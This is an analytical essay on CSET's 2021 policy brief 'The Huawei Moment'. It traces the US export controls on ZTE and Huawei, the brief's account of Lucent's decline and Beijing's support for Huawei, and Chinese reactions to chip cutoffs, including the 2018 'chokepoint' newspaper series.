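# CSET's "The Huawei Moment" and Chinese Reactions to the US Chip Sanctions

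## What the report is and which sanctions it leaves out

*The Huawei Moment* is a July 2021 policy brief by Alex Rubin, Alan Omar Loera Martinez, Jake Dow and Anna Puglisi. By the time mobile operators began to build 5G networks, no US company could supply a complete one, and the market leader was Huawei, a Chinese firm. The brief examines how the US government let a rival power take the lead in equipment on which its own communications depend, and how officials could prevent the same thing in other fields, such as AI, biotechnology and clean energy. Very roughly, it argues that Huawei took the lead because Beijing backed it for decades while American officials and investors let their own equipment makers decline.

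The publisher, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington that studies what new technologies mean for national security. Puglisi, a senior fellow there, was previously the US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia. Rubin was a student research analyst, Loera Martinez a fellow at the University of Texas at El Paso, and Dow a consultant. The brief's notes often cite Dow's Cambridge master's thesis on US policy towards China's rise in telecommunications.

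Ren Zhengfei, a former military engineer, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. The company began by reselling other firms' telecommunications devices and grew into a maker of network equipment and mobile phones. It also owns HiSilicon, a chip designer that matters a good deal for the sanctions.

5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks. It is faster and more reliable than 4G and can connect many more kinds of device, from household appliances to vehicles. Network equipment is the hardware that an operator installs to run its service, not its customers' phones. Operators mostly build 5G on top of their 4G networks, so a country that bought Huawei's 4G equipment has to pay to remove it if it wants a different supplier. Rubin and colleagues count three competitors (Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung) and judge that only Huawei could provide a whole 5G network from end to end. "The Huawei Moment"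 gives more space to the danger that China could shut a network down in a crisis than to the more familiar worry about espionage. It quotes Thomas Donahue, a former White House cyber official, who considered a shutdown the greater problem.

### Where the brief stops

"The Huawei Moment" deliberately ends its account in 2018. In a scope note, Rubin and colleagues explain that they are studying the factors that made Huawei the leader in 5G equipment before the United States "launched its pressure campaign in 2018". They acknowledge that the campaign then caused Huawei "significant economic and technological challenges", and mention its phone business in particular, but they do not try to measure the damage. This limit is reasonable, since a ban from 2019 cannot explain a lead that Huawei already had, but readers who want to know whether the sanctions worked will find very little. The background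 pages on 5G include a short passage on the restrictions of 2019 and 2020. Near the end, Rubin and colleagues judge that tariffs and trade sanctions "probably will be ineffective" at correcting imbalances in industries that depend on know-how, but they do not test this against what happened to Huawei.

*The Huawei Moment* describes Chinese plans, subsidies and loans in some detail, but it does not survey how Chinese officials, scholars or companies reacted to American pressure. CSET has published work of that kind, much of it by Ben Murphy, who did not co-write *The Huawei Moment* and is not thanked in it. Murphy manages the centre's translations and spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, partly as a linguist and analyst, according to Murphy's CSET page. Two works listed there concern Chinese reactions. *Chokepoints* (May 2022) translates a 2018 series of articles in which a Chinese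 state newspaper examined 35 technologies that China had to import. The other summarises how Chinese media received three American moves on AI in autumn 2019, including an Entity List decision. If someone credits a finding about Chinese views to *The Huawei Moment*, it very likely comes from one of these works or another CSET translation.

### The sanctions in order

All the measures below came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers only items that are "subject to" it, and most of what happened to Huawei depended on the meaning of that phrase. BIS explained the phrase in *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Goods, software and technology of American origin can be subject to the regulations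 anywhere in the world. A foreign-made item is subject to them if controlled American content makes up more than a certain percentage of it. An item with no American content can also be subject to them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment.

The first of the chip sanctions was against ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, and grew out of an ordinary enforcement case. In March 2017 ZTE settled charges that it had shipped American equipment to Iran and telecommunications equipment to North Korea without permission. It admitted 380 violations, including 96 for trying to obstruct the investigation, and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS imposed a seven-year ban on ZTE's access to American exports, but suspended it on condition that the company commit no further violations and tell the truth.

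ZTE falsely assured the US government in two letters that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid all but one of those people their 2016 bonus. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the ban through its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, with an end date of 13 March 2025.

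A denial order of this kind is about as harsh as export controls get. ZTE could no longer buy, receive, use or negotiate over any item exported from the United States under the regulations, and it could not apply for a licence to do so. Nobody, American or foreign, could export or re-export such items to ZTE, finance its purchases of them, or service American equipment it already owned. When pleading for leniency, ZTE had told BIS that being placed on the denied list "would effectively destroy the Company".

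The ban lasted about three months. On 8 June 2018 BIS approved a new settlement that required ZTE to pay the Commerce Department $1 billion within 60 days, and in July BIS ended the ban.

Huawei's case began in the same way, with Iran, and took a different legal form. With *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS placed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, with effect from 16 May 2019. HiSilicon was one of the 68. As its main ground BIS pointed to a federal indictment in New York, which charged Huawei on 13 counts, including the supply of American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence. (BIS did not have to wait for a conviction. It needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests.)

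From that date anyone who wanted to send Huawei an item subject to the regulations needed a licence, and BIS would review each application with a presumption of denial. On paper, this was milder than ZTE's denial order because a licence remained possible. Within a week BIS softened it further with a temporary general licence that let some existing business continue, such as supporting networks already in service. BIS later explained that this was to give companies time to move to other suppliers. It extended the licence repeatedly, into August 2020. In August 2019 it added another 46 Huawei affiliates to the list.

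### A Huawei chip from a Taiwanese factory

The listing left a large gap. For example, HiSilicon could design a processor for a Huawei phone and send the design to a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in Taiwan. The foundry could then make and test the chips on American machines and ship them to Huawei in Shenzhen.

After May 2019 the foundry still needed no US licence for that shipment. The chip came from Taiwan, so it was not of American origin. The American machines used to make it did not count as American content, so it would normally pass the content test too. The remaining test was the foreign direct product rule, which was narrow at the time. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, the rule applied only when both the American technology and the finished foreign product were controlled for "national security" reasons,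 and relatively few products are. An ordinary phone processor was not controlled for those reasons.

Commerce officials came to describe this as evasion. In a May 2020 press release, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, they complained that Huawei was undermining the listing by "commissioning their production in overseas foundries using U.S. equipment". Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, added that Huawei's effort to become independent was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". The complaint is fair enough given the purpose of the listing, but the 2019 rule did not legally cover a chip like the one in the example, and officials who wanted to stop it had to write a new rule.

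A rule published in the Federal Register, effective 15 May 2020, attached a footnote to Huawei's entries on the Entity List. The footnote brings foreign-made items under US control in two situations. In the first, HiSilicon designs a chip with certain American software, such as the programs engineers use to lay out circuits, and the design itself becomes subject to the regulations. The second concerns factories and applies to the Taiwanese foundry.

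For the factory provision to apply, several things have to be true at once, and in the example they all are:

- A listed Huawei company produced the design. HiSilicon did.
- The foundry uses equipment that is essential to making the chip to that design, and the equipment is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. Testing machines count.
- The foundry knows that the chip is going to a listed Huawei company.

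The chip is then subject to US regulations, although it has never been in the United States and may contain nothing American, and the foundry needs a licence to ship it. BIS works through nearly the same case in the rule itself and makes clear that equipment built outside the United States also counts if it is the direct product of the specified American technology. So a foundry could not avoid the rule just by buying Japanese or European machines based on that technology. Chips already in production before 15 May could still go to Huawei without the new licence if they shipped before midnight on 14 September 2020.

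The factory provision of May still left a way around it, because it depended on who had designed the chip. It did not apply if a Taiwanese company designed its own phone processor, had the same foundry make it on the same machines and sold it to Huawei off the shelf.

BIS dealt with that on 17 August 2020, in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The revised rule covers items for Huawei "whether or not specifically designed by or for Huawei", as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb put it in *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei*. It requires a licence if a listed Huawei company is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user, or if the seller knows that the chip will go into any part, component or equipment that such a company produces, buys or orders. Huawei therefore could not get around the rule by having another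 manufacturer put the chip into a module first. The Commerce Department said in *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* that foreign chips made with American technology would now face restriction "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips".

The same August rule added 38 more affiliates, many of them in Huawei's cloud computing business, which brought the number of listed Huawei entities to 153. It also ended the temporary general licence. Companies and trade associations had asked BIS to keep the licence, partly because phones and networks that no longer received software fixes would be open to attack. BIS granted only a narrow permanent exemption for security work.

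The brief describes these rules only once, and it combines two of them. Rubin and colleagues write that Washington had most recently stopped any firm that uses American chipmaking equipment "from providing any chips to Huawei", and they cite the Commerce press release of May 2020, which covers only chips made to Huawei's own designs. "Any chips" fits the August rule much better, but even that rule only requires a licence, so officials can still allow some sales.

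The AI chips that Huawei designs today are subject to newer controls, which depend on how powerful a chip is and where its designer is headquartered. BIS tightened these controls on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which gives foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is a restricted data-centre chip. The direct product rule for advanced computing chips still applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

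## How the report explains Huawei's rise and the American decline

All of these controls came after Huawei had won its lead. Rubin and colleagues begin their explanation of that lead in the twentieth century, when American companies dominated the business.

### The end of the Bell System

For most of that century AT&T ran the American telephone network as a monopoly, under an agreement it reached with the government in 1913. It owned the long-distance lines, the regional phone companies, the manufacturer Western Electric, and Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. Rubin and colleagues think Bell Labs succeeded largely because it had steady funding and a guaranteed customer. Revenue from phone service paid for research whether or not a given project worked, and AT&T's phone companies bought the resulting equipment.

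In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to spin off its local business as seven regional companies. Those companies could then buy equipment from anyone, and because they came to compete with AT&T for local calls, they had a good reason not to buy from its factories. So in the mid-1990s AT&T spun off its equipment business, along with most of Bell Labs, as a new company called Lucent.

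Lucent was the largest telecommunications equipment company in the world in 1999, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. By 2006 its revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion and its workforce to 29,800, and the French company Alcatel took it over that December. Nokia bought the merged firm in 2015.

Rubin and colleagues emphasize research spending. Lucent cut its research budget by 76 percent, from about $5 billion a year between 1998 and 2000 to about $1.2 billion a year between 2004 and 2006, which left it with little groundwork for new products. But its revenue fell by 77 percent between 1999 and 2006, so it was still spending roughly the same share of revenue on research, about 13 or 14 percent. It had also shed its business-network and microelectronics divisions in 2001, and presumably their research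 budgets went with them. The cut looks like at least as much a result of Lucent's collapse as a cause of it.

The telecoms bubble is a better candidate, but the brief gives it very little space. The main source for this part of the brief, American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?* (2020), covers it in much more detail. Its author, Robert Atkinson, blames the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made the regional companies open their networks to competitors. More than 2,000 new phone companies raised $82 billion and came to account for half of Lucent's sales to network operators. Lucent let them buy on credit, extending $1.5 billion by 2000. Then the new companies went under. Lucent had also bought nearly forty businesses in five years, one of them for over $20 billion, and was short of cash when the market crashed. Rubin and colleagues mention neither the Act nor the lending.

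Huawei, a subsidised Chinese rival, was too small to have caused the crash, although it may well have made the recovery harder. It earned just over $2 billion in 2002, according to the Center for American Progress' *There Is a Solution to the Huawei Challenge* (2020), the brief's main source on China. Lucent lost $16.1 billion in 2001 alone.

Ericsson went through the same crash, faced the same Chinese competitor and survived. Atkinson, writing in American Affairs, attributes this to its ownership. A Swedish bank and the Wallenberg family controlled most of the votes and were willing to sit through losses, so Ericsson kept more of its engineers. Its sales fell by 49 percent between 2001 and 2003, while its research staff fell by 34 percent. European governments also helped by insisting on one mobile standard, GSM, when Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel had bet on another. Lazonick and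 March, in the 2010 version of their paper, say that "strategic missteps and financial excesses" made Lucent's decline worse. This evidence supports the brief's complaint about short-term thinking more than the idea that Lucent mainly lacked a watchful government.

Other American technology companies could in principle have taken Lucent's place. Rubin and colleagues think they stayed out partly because telecom equipment has low profit margins. The report gives 2020 margins of about 8 percent at Huawei, 6 at Ericsson and 3 at Nokia, against 21 to 42 percent at five big American technology firms. The comparison is not quite fair because the report's notes cite gross margins for Amazon and Apple, which don't subtract spending on things like research and marketing. The gap probably holds for Microsoft and Alphabet.

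Time was the other obstacle, because a new generation of mobile network arrives about once a decade. Jon Gertner, who wrote a history of Bell Labs, told CSET that Silicon Valley labs usually give a project two or three years. (The brief later cites the same interview for a figure of three to five years.) A company with either time limit would not have started work on 5G equipment in 2009, as Huawei says it did.

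### What Washington knew

Rubin and colleagues criticize the US government most. Drawing on Dow's thesis, they argue that from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s American officials wanted stable relations with China and expected trade to make China more cooperative. Those who worried about China focused mostly on its military and the South China Sea. Economic and security agencies worked separately, and helping an equipment maker would have looked like industrial policy, which a former National Security Council official called "so anathematic" to many people in power. A House committee investigated Huawei in 2012, but nobody followed up with help for its competitors.

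Rubin and colleagues' main example of a missed warning is *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (Lucky and Eisenberg, 2006), a report by a National Research Council committee. The committee warned that without a continuing focus on research, the United States would have to buy more of its telecommunications technology abroad. It listed five risks, including dependence on foreign suppliers for "critical defense needs" and opportunities for other countries to put security holes into networks. Rubin and colleagues call the report the first clear "wake up call" and complain that neither the National Security Council nor the White House science office coordinated a response.

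This makes the report sound more like a security alert than it was. The National Science Foundation sponsored it, and the committee's job was to assess the state of American telecommunications research. The report raised security risks as part of its case for funding more of that research. Rubin and colleagues say the report identified China and Huawei as a growing threat, but its executive summary, on the National Academies site, refers more loosely to competition from "Asian and European countries". The call for funding also had opponents. A trade-press comment from Fierce Network, *telecommunication research crisis*, rejected the committee's idea of a new coordinating agency on the ground that innovation comes from individuals.

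There had been earlier warnings. In CSIS's *Telecom and National Security*, James Lewis writes that the Defense Department began asking about foreign telecom suppliers in 2002 and that the National Security Agency produced a study, still classified, in 2003. "The approach we chose was to ignore it," Lewis adds. If Lewis is right, Washington's record is worse than the brief suggests, because its own security agencies had seen the problem.

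### What Beijing gave Huawei

The Chinese government had no such qualms about industrial policy. In 1996 it chose five domestic makers of telephone switches, including Huawei and ZTE, to replace foreign suppliers, and told state bodies at every level to support them. The Center for American Progress study by Melanie Hart and Jordan Link describes two stages of this support. Until about 2008 Huawei was short of money and relied on direct help, such as research grants, state contracts and loans from state banks. Later it had plenty of revenue, and the state helped mostly by reserving a share of the home market for it and providing cheap credit.

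Huawei also needed know-how. "The Huawei Moment" mentions joint ventures and reverse engineering only briefly, but Atkinson explains in American Affairs how the knowledge moved. Most of this transfer was legal. China required foreign companies that wanted to sell there to manufacture locally with Chinese partners. A Belgian subsidiary of the American firm ITT was the first to hand over its technology, the System 12 switch, then the most advanced in the world, and its rivals followed to avoid losing the market. Chinese ministries sent engineers from other domestic firms to train at the joint ventures. A state-funded team built China's first digital switch in 1991, and some of the engineers who knew it then left for Huawei, which paid better, and helped develop Huawei's own switch.

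The home market mattered more as Huawei grew. According to the Center for American Progress, Beijing ordered the state-owned mobile operators to buy at least 70 percent of their 4G equipment from Huawei and ZTE. China accounted for about 40 percent of world demand for that equipment.

Chinese state banks lent money to foreign operators, who spent it on Huawei equipment. Hart and Link found 99 such loans between 1997 and 2019, worth just under $14.8 billion in 46 countries. African borrowers took 57 of them, worth $4.7 billion, while 14 loans in Europe came to nearly as much. Some customers reportedly had up to three years before their first payment. Competitors told Hart and Link that they could sometimes match Huawei's price but not the loan that came with it.

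Huawei's prices were also low, typically at least 30 percent below those of rivals. Rubin and colleagues took that figure mainly from Hart and Link, who took it from two newspaper articles. Huawei's own explanation for the low prices includes cheap labour, efficient management and the "laziness" of its competitors.

Beijing also gave Huawei diplomatic backing, most usefully in the bodies that set technical standards. A company whose patented technology goes into a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it. In 2016, the body that sets mobile standards had to choose a 5G coding scheme, which lets a receiver correct errors in a signal. Qualcomm, an American chip company, had the more proven method, and Huawei promoted another, called polar codes. Hart and Link of the Center for American Progress report that Chinese authorities told all Chinese companies to back Huawei. Lenovo, a Chinese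 computer maker, later said it would have preferred Qualcomm's method throughout. The members split the decision in two, and each company won one part.

"The Huawei Moment" also cites theft as a factor in Huawei's rise. In 2003 Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, sued Huawei over copied software, and Huawei admitted that an employee had copied 2 percent of the operating software for a router. US prosecutors later accused Huawei of stealing the design of a phone-testing robot from T-Mobile and of paying bonuses to staff who obtained competitors' secrets. Rubin and colleagues write that Huawei "was indicted numerous times since 2003", but the Cisco case was a civil suit. None of their examples involves 5G equipment, and they do not estimate how much Huawei gained from theft.

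American Affairs makes a more serious allegation, that Chinese hackers were inside Nortel's computers from at least 2000. Nortel's former head of cybersecurity thought the stolen documents had probably reached Huawei, an informed guess that Atkinson quotes as opinion.

### How much the support explains

The Center for American Progress calculated from Huawei's annual reports that the company received about $235 million a year in government grants from 2015 to 2019, or nearly $1.2 billion in total. Most of the money was for research. Rubin and colleagues chart Huawei's own research spending without giving the figures, so any comparison is rough. Huawei's revenue in 2018 was just over $105 billion. If it spent the same share of revenue on research as Lucent did in 1999, its 2018 research budget was nearly $14 billion, and the grants covered less than 2 percent of it. Huawei also claims to have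 spent $1.4 billion on 5G research in 2017 and 2018. Even if all the grants from those two years had gone to 5G, Huawei would still have paid for about two thirds of that research itself.

The direct subsidies of recent years explain very little of Huawei's rise. Earlier support may have done more. A Shenzhen bank lent Huawei 30 million yuan when it had very little capital, and a loan like that can decide whether a company survives. Rubin and colleagues accept that indirect support had become the core of the help, so most of their explanation depends on things that are much harder to measure than a grant.

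Customers have to repay the foreign loans, for example, so the subsidy is only the difference between the terms they got and what a commercial bank would have offered. Hart and Link could find the interest rate for just 32 of the 99 loans, and half of those rates were 2 percent or less. The loans average around $640 million a year, which would matter a great deal to a phone company in Kenya or Serbia but much less to a supplier with Huawei's revenue.

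Tax breaks may be worth more than either. American Affairs repeats a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion in state support over 25 years. Tax breaks from 2008 to 2018 make up $25 billion of that, a yearly average roughly ten times the annual grants. The largest item, $46.3 billion, is credit that Huawei or its customers could draw on, but how much they used is disputed. In 2011 one Huawei executive said customers had used about $10 billion of a $30 billion credit line, and another said $2.99 billion. The brief does not include the $75 billion estimate.

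That leaves the home market, which is probably most of the explanation. With 70 percent of a Chinese market that made up 40 percent of world demand, Huawei and ZTE could count on 28 percent of world sales before they sold anything abroad. Several equipment vendors told Hart and Link that this was among Huawei's biggest advantages. The evidence is fairly thin, though. The 70 percent figure comes from interviews. Hart and Link also say that Beijing was moving purchases from foreign to domestic suppliers, but the foreign companies they list for 2008 already had only about 30 percent of the Chinese market, the same as in the 4G years. If those numbers are right, Huawei and ZTE took their added share mostly from smaller Chinese firms.

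A protected home market was also not unusual. "The Huawei Moment" says that China's support went "far beyond traditional industrial policies" in Europe and Asia. Yet according to American Affairs, Deutsche Telekom bought 99.5 percent of its equipment from German firms between 1994 and 1998, and the corresponding French, Dutch and British shares were 100 percent. China's market was less closed than these but far bigger.

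Beijing picked five switch makers in 1996, and only Huawei went on to lead the world. ZTE did well, but Datang, Julong and Jinpeng did not become global suppliers. State support may have been necessary for Huawei, whose founder said in 2002 that the company would no longer exist without protection at home. But it clearly wasn't sufficient, and studying only the winner tends to overstate the effect of that support. "The Huawei Moment" credits Huawei's strategy and research base, but concludes that government policy was "largely responsible" for the company's accelerated growth.

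"The Huawei Moment" addresses one objection in a footnote. In another 2020 report, on China's economic impact on developed countries, Atkinson had argued that Chinese state support reduces innovation overall. The footnote replies that in this case it helped the growth and quality of Huawei's products. Both claims can be true, because if subsidies help Huawei improve but take away sales that would have paid for research at Lucent and Nortel, the industry as a whole may invent less. The brief makes almost the same point in its passage on Lucent, so the footnote does not really answer Atkinson.

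The brief depends on Atkinson and on Hart and Link throughout. Atkinson's essay is cited in 17 of the 24 notes on the collapse of the American industry, and Hart and Link's study in 15 of the 22 on Chinese government support. Gertner's book supplies nearly all of the Bell Labs history, and Dow's thesis most of the account of American policy. These are reasonable sources, and a policy brief does not have to do archival work. But Atkinson's essay and Hart and Link's study, both published in 2020, argue for a policy, and the brief's more than 200 notes could easily make its evidence look more independent than it is. Published responses to the brief are hard to find, so its influence is difficult to judge.

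### From one company to other technologies

Rubin and colleagues think China could exploit three features of 5G equipment: it needed a lot of research money up front, earned small margins, and took close to a decade to pay off. They expect the United States to lose ground in other technologies with these features unless the government changes the incentives, but they do not check whether AI, biotechnology or clean energy has them. AI is an odd fit because the American companies that do much of the AI work are the same high-margin firms that supposedly found network equipment too unprofitable.

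They also draw five lessons about Chinese practice, which they hope analysts can turn into warning signs:

- When Beijing makes a technology a priority in its plans, it will accept waste and losses to get it.
- It uses many different actors, including universities, private firms and small businesses in the United States, so a foreign company may in effect be competing with the Chinese state.
- Foreign companies want access to the Chinese market and are therefore reluctant to complain or sue.
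- Much of the support is in a legal grey area, where unclear ownership and funding let Beijing deny involvement.
- Support builds up over many years, and skills that one company acquires spread to others.

The lessons are plausible, but they are based less on the Huawei case than the heading "Lessons from the Huawei Moment" implies. Every note in that part of the brief cites the same two books on Chinese technology acquisition, and Puglisi co-wrote one and contributed to the other. The lessons are also rather imprecise as warning signs. It is easy to spot a technology that a Chinese government plan names as a priority, but the plans name a great many, and the brief offers no way to tell which will produce the next Huawei.

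Rubin and colleagues list six tools for an American response, all of which the government has used before: research funding, tax incentives, public procurement, education, technology alliances and export finance. Their best example is procurement. In the 1960s the Air Force and NASA bought so many early computer chips that the price of one specialised chip fell from $1,000 to between $20 and $30 within a few years. Some of the other tools look small relative to the problem. The tax credit, for example, saves a small business at most $1.25 million. Rubin and colleagues do not estimate what any of the six would cost or say which would have kept Lucent in business.

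Their doubts about tariffs and trade sanctions follow from the same concern with timing. Tariffs apply to goods that cross a border, and an early-stage technology often has no goods to tax. By the time there is a product, the know-how and the trained people may already be in China. This argument is sensible for emerging technologies but hardly applies to 5G equipment, which companies were already selling worldwide. For that equipment, Hart and Link wanted the United States and its allies to investigate China's subsidies together and agree on trade remedies. As for sanctions on an established company, ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) puts Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market at 29 percent in early 2018 and 31 percent by 2024.

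## What Chinese officials, scholars and companies said about losing foreign chips

The most detailed Chinese account of what foreign suppliers could cut off came out during the ZTE ban. On 19 April 2018, four days after the Commerce Department activated the ban, Science and Technology Daily began a series on chokepoint technologies, which China had to import and foreign suppliers could withhold. The newspaper, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology oversees, published 35 articles in the series, the last on 3 July, more than ten months before Washington listed Huawei.

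*Chokepoints*, by Ben Murphy of CSET, analyses the newspaper's series, and its appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, summarises every article. Chinese officials had complained for years that others control the country's "key and core technologies", but they rarely said which technologies or who controlled them. Murphy considered the series a notable exception because its reporters named both. The reporters also asked what would happen to Chinese industry if a particular supplier stopped selling.

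In May 2021, CSET published a translation, edited by Murphy, of *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* by China's Ministry of Education. ("Stranglehold" and "chokepoint" translate the same Chinese word.) The ministry posted this digest of the articles in September 2020, and parts of it are gloomier than the originals. Its entry on chips, for example, keeps the finding that Chinese factories were two generations behind but leaves out the engineers who expected to catch up.

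### Lithography, chips and design software

In each article, the reporter explained what one technology does, usually named the leading foreign companies, and interviewed Chinese engineers, professors and executives about why China was behind. Defense One (2024) counts eight of the 35 technologies as part of designing or making advanced chips. The others include landing-gear steel and the bearings in tunnel-boring machines.

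The series opened with lithography machines, which print the pattern of a circuit onto silicon with light. The best ones come from ASML, a Dutch company. The digest from China's Ministry of Education puts the precision of the best Chinese machine at 90 nanometres, the level of a processor that went on sale in 2004. By the time of the series, foreign machines had reached a dozen or so. The reporter, Gao Bo, interviewed He Rongming, who ran Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a company that the government set up in 2002 to fill this gap. On a trip to Germany an engineer told He Rongming that SMEE could not build such a machine even with a full set of blueprints. (The newspaper's account of the trip mentions only "an engineer", whereas CSET's appendix makes it an ASML engineer.)

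He Rongming said it took a few years to understand the remark. According to Science and Technology Daily, SMEE's best machine had 30,000 mechanical parts and more than 200 sensors, all of which had to be stable. The people who build such a machine know much that isn't in any drawing.

The second article was about ZTE, which relied completely on American and British suppliers for certain high-speed chips. The experts disagreed about how long China would need to catch up. One person who had left the chip industry said a start-up could spend over a billion dollars on trial and error and still "come up with nothing". Hu Weiwu, who was responsible for the Loongson processor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China could have coped if the embargo had come in 2023, and that Chinese chips and software might compete with Intel and Microsoft as early as 2025. These dates may be optimistic,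 since Hu was forecasting the success of a product from the institute where Hu worked.

A later article covered circuit design software, a market in which three foreign companies earned 70 percent of global revenue. Xia Gang, chief engineer of a Chinese information-security institute, thought the effect of an embargo would depend on how long it lasted. During a short one, Chinese engineers would use pirated copies until it ended, and domestic software makers would gain nothing. One lasting decades would force China to "stand on its own feet". Two years after Xia said this, the United States restricted the use of American design software for Huawei's chips and set no end date.

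Many of the people in the series worked for companies trying to replace the foreign product, so they had reason to say both that the gap was serious and that they could close it with government help. Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, are an example. On 19 April the newspaper printed the second half of the lithography article on the same page as a report that China no longer depended entirely on imports for high-end microelectronic chemicals. That report came from an event that Jiangsu Brivan, a photoresist company, held with a Beijing university, and it quoted the company's chairman, Zong Jian. Six weeks later Zong was one of the experts in the chokepoint article on photoresists, and said the biggest problem was raw materials, which were "lacking domestically". Both reports can be true, but they give very different impressions of the industry.

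### Why Chinese companies bought foreign parts

The reporters put much of the blame on Chinese buyers. According to CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, Chinese companies caused many of the dependencies themselves because they trusted established foreign suppliers more than untested domestic ones. An oil company told one maker of underwater connectors that Chinese firms "wouldn't dare to use" a domestic connector, because a failure on the seabed would cost far more than the part. Some robotics companies preferred second-hand foreign robots to new Chinese ones. Banks would not consider Chinese database software.

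These decisions were sensible for each buyer, but together they kept domestic suppliers behind. A supplier with few customers gets little feedback, so its product improves slowly, which gives the next customer a reason to buy abroad. Xia described the design software business this way.

University research helped less than it could have because much of it never reached the market. In fuel cells, universities and institutes did most of the work while companies waited to see what happened. In aviation software, only the unit that had written a program could understand it, and nobody bothered to improve the interface. Yao Weixing, a professor who wrote such software, wanted universities to change their annual evaluations so that researchers could spend several years finishing a program.

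In *The Huawei Moment*, Rubin and colleagues warn that a foreign company may in effect be competing with the Chinese state, while CSET's summary of *Chokepoints* describes private and state-owned firms that put their profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policies. These accounts seem to conflict, probably because they involve different customers. Beijing could order state-owned mobile operators to buy from Huawei and ZTE, but a phone maker that needed capacitors could buy Japanese ones.

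Li Guojie, a computer scientist whom the newspaper had interviewed about ZTE, wanted to give chipmakers something like Huawei's protected market. In *“中兴事件”给科技工作的启示* (2018), an editorial on the lessons of the ZTE case, Li argued that domestic chip and software makers needed buyers more than research grants. Li reasoned that complex products improve through use, but latecomers' products get few chances to be used in a winner-take-all market. Li concluded that government departments and state-owned enterprises should serve as a "base area" for domestic suppliers.

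Li wrote that China, which was importing more than $260 billion of chips a year, could not replace them all and did not need to. Li argued that officials should sort the imports by urgency and focus on the ones that foreigners could use against China. Li was also impatient with people who wanted the problem solved at once, since building up the surrounding industry might cost a trillion yuan or more.

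### The public argument in 2018

ZTE's chairman, Yin Yimin, sounded much more alarmed, saying on 20 April 2018 that the ban could put the company into immediate "shock" and harm its 80,000 employees, according to Wang and Li's *国内芯片为什么会被“掐脖子”* (2018), an article in China Youth Daily. Yin had reason to stress the damage, because ZTE was trying to get the ban lifted. Officials were calmer. Chen Yin, chief engineer at the industry ministry, promised breakthroughs in core technology but also said that China would stay open to cooperation, according to CRI's *China to seek breakthroughs in core technologies* (2018). Jack Ma, then chair of the internet company Alibaba, criticized companies like his own, complaining in CRI's *Core technology key to digital economy development* (2018) that really big companies pay too much attention to market share.

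Within days of the ZTE order, Xi Jinping called core technologies "important instruments of the state". The order was a clear example of a problem that already worried Chinese leaders. The timeline in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* shows that Xi had raised the subject repeatedly in a speech two years earlier. China's 2016 innovation strategy also complained that others controlled key technologies.

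In a speech in Beijing on 21 June, while the series was still running, Science and Technology Daily editor Liu Yadong said that the gap with the West should be common knowledge. He said it had become a problem only because people who hyped Chinese achievements "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves", according to the South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader*. The speech set off a fierce argument between what China Policy's *Don't believe the hype* called "patriots and rationalists".

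One example of the hype came two weeks after the series ended, when the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *China stands firm to bridge gap in core technology* (2018) cited the test flight of the C919 airliner as evidence of progress. Liu's reporters had pointed out that the landing gear on the first C919 prototype was made with imported materials.

The series was candid, but it was also part of a campaign by its editor, and it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believed. Liu thought the leaders had been misled, which suggests the articles did not simply pass on their views. The Ministry of Education posted a digest in 2020, which is better evidence of official interest, though the digest still used the figures from 2018.

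English-language readers mostly learned of the series from Murphy. The Register called it a rare admission of economic and technological vulnerability. The Wire China found it unusually candid but "slightly dated", a fair description given that the articles were nearly four years old when *Chokepoints* appeared. CSET's claim that the series had gone largely unnoticed outside China slightly overstates the case, since Liu's speech got English coverage at the time. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024) describes the series' list of 35 technologies as the most complete and concrete one available. In May 2025, Zhang's *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* reviewed the whole list to see how many China could now make.

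### The listings of October 2019

CSET studied Chinese reactions more directly after 7 October 2019, when the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Huawei, which Washington had listed in May, was not one of them. Most were regional government bodies, and the others included AI and surveillance companies such as iFlytek, SenseTime and Hikvision. CSET researchers searched for Chinese articles by keyword on Google, Baidu and the messaging app WeChat between 14 November 2019 and 27 January 2020.

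Foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to interfere in China's affairs. He was defending China's policy in Xinjiang and did not address whether losing American chips would hurt.

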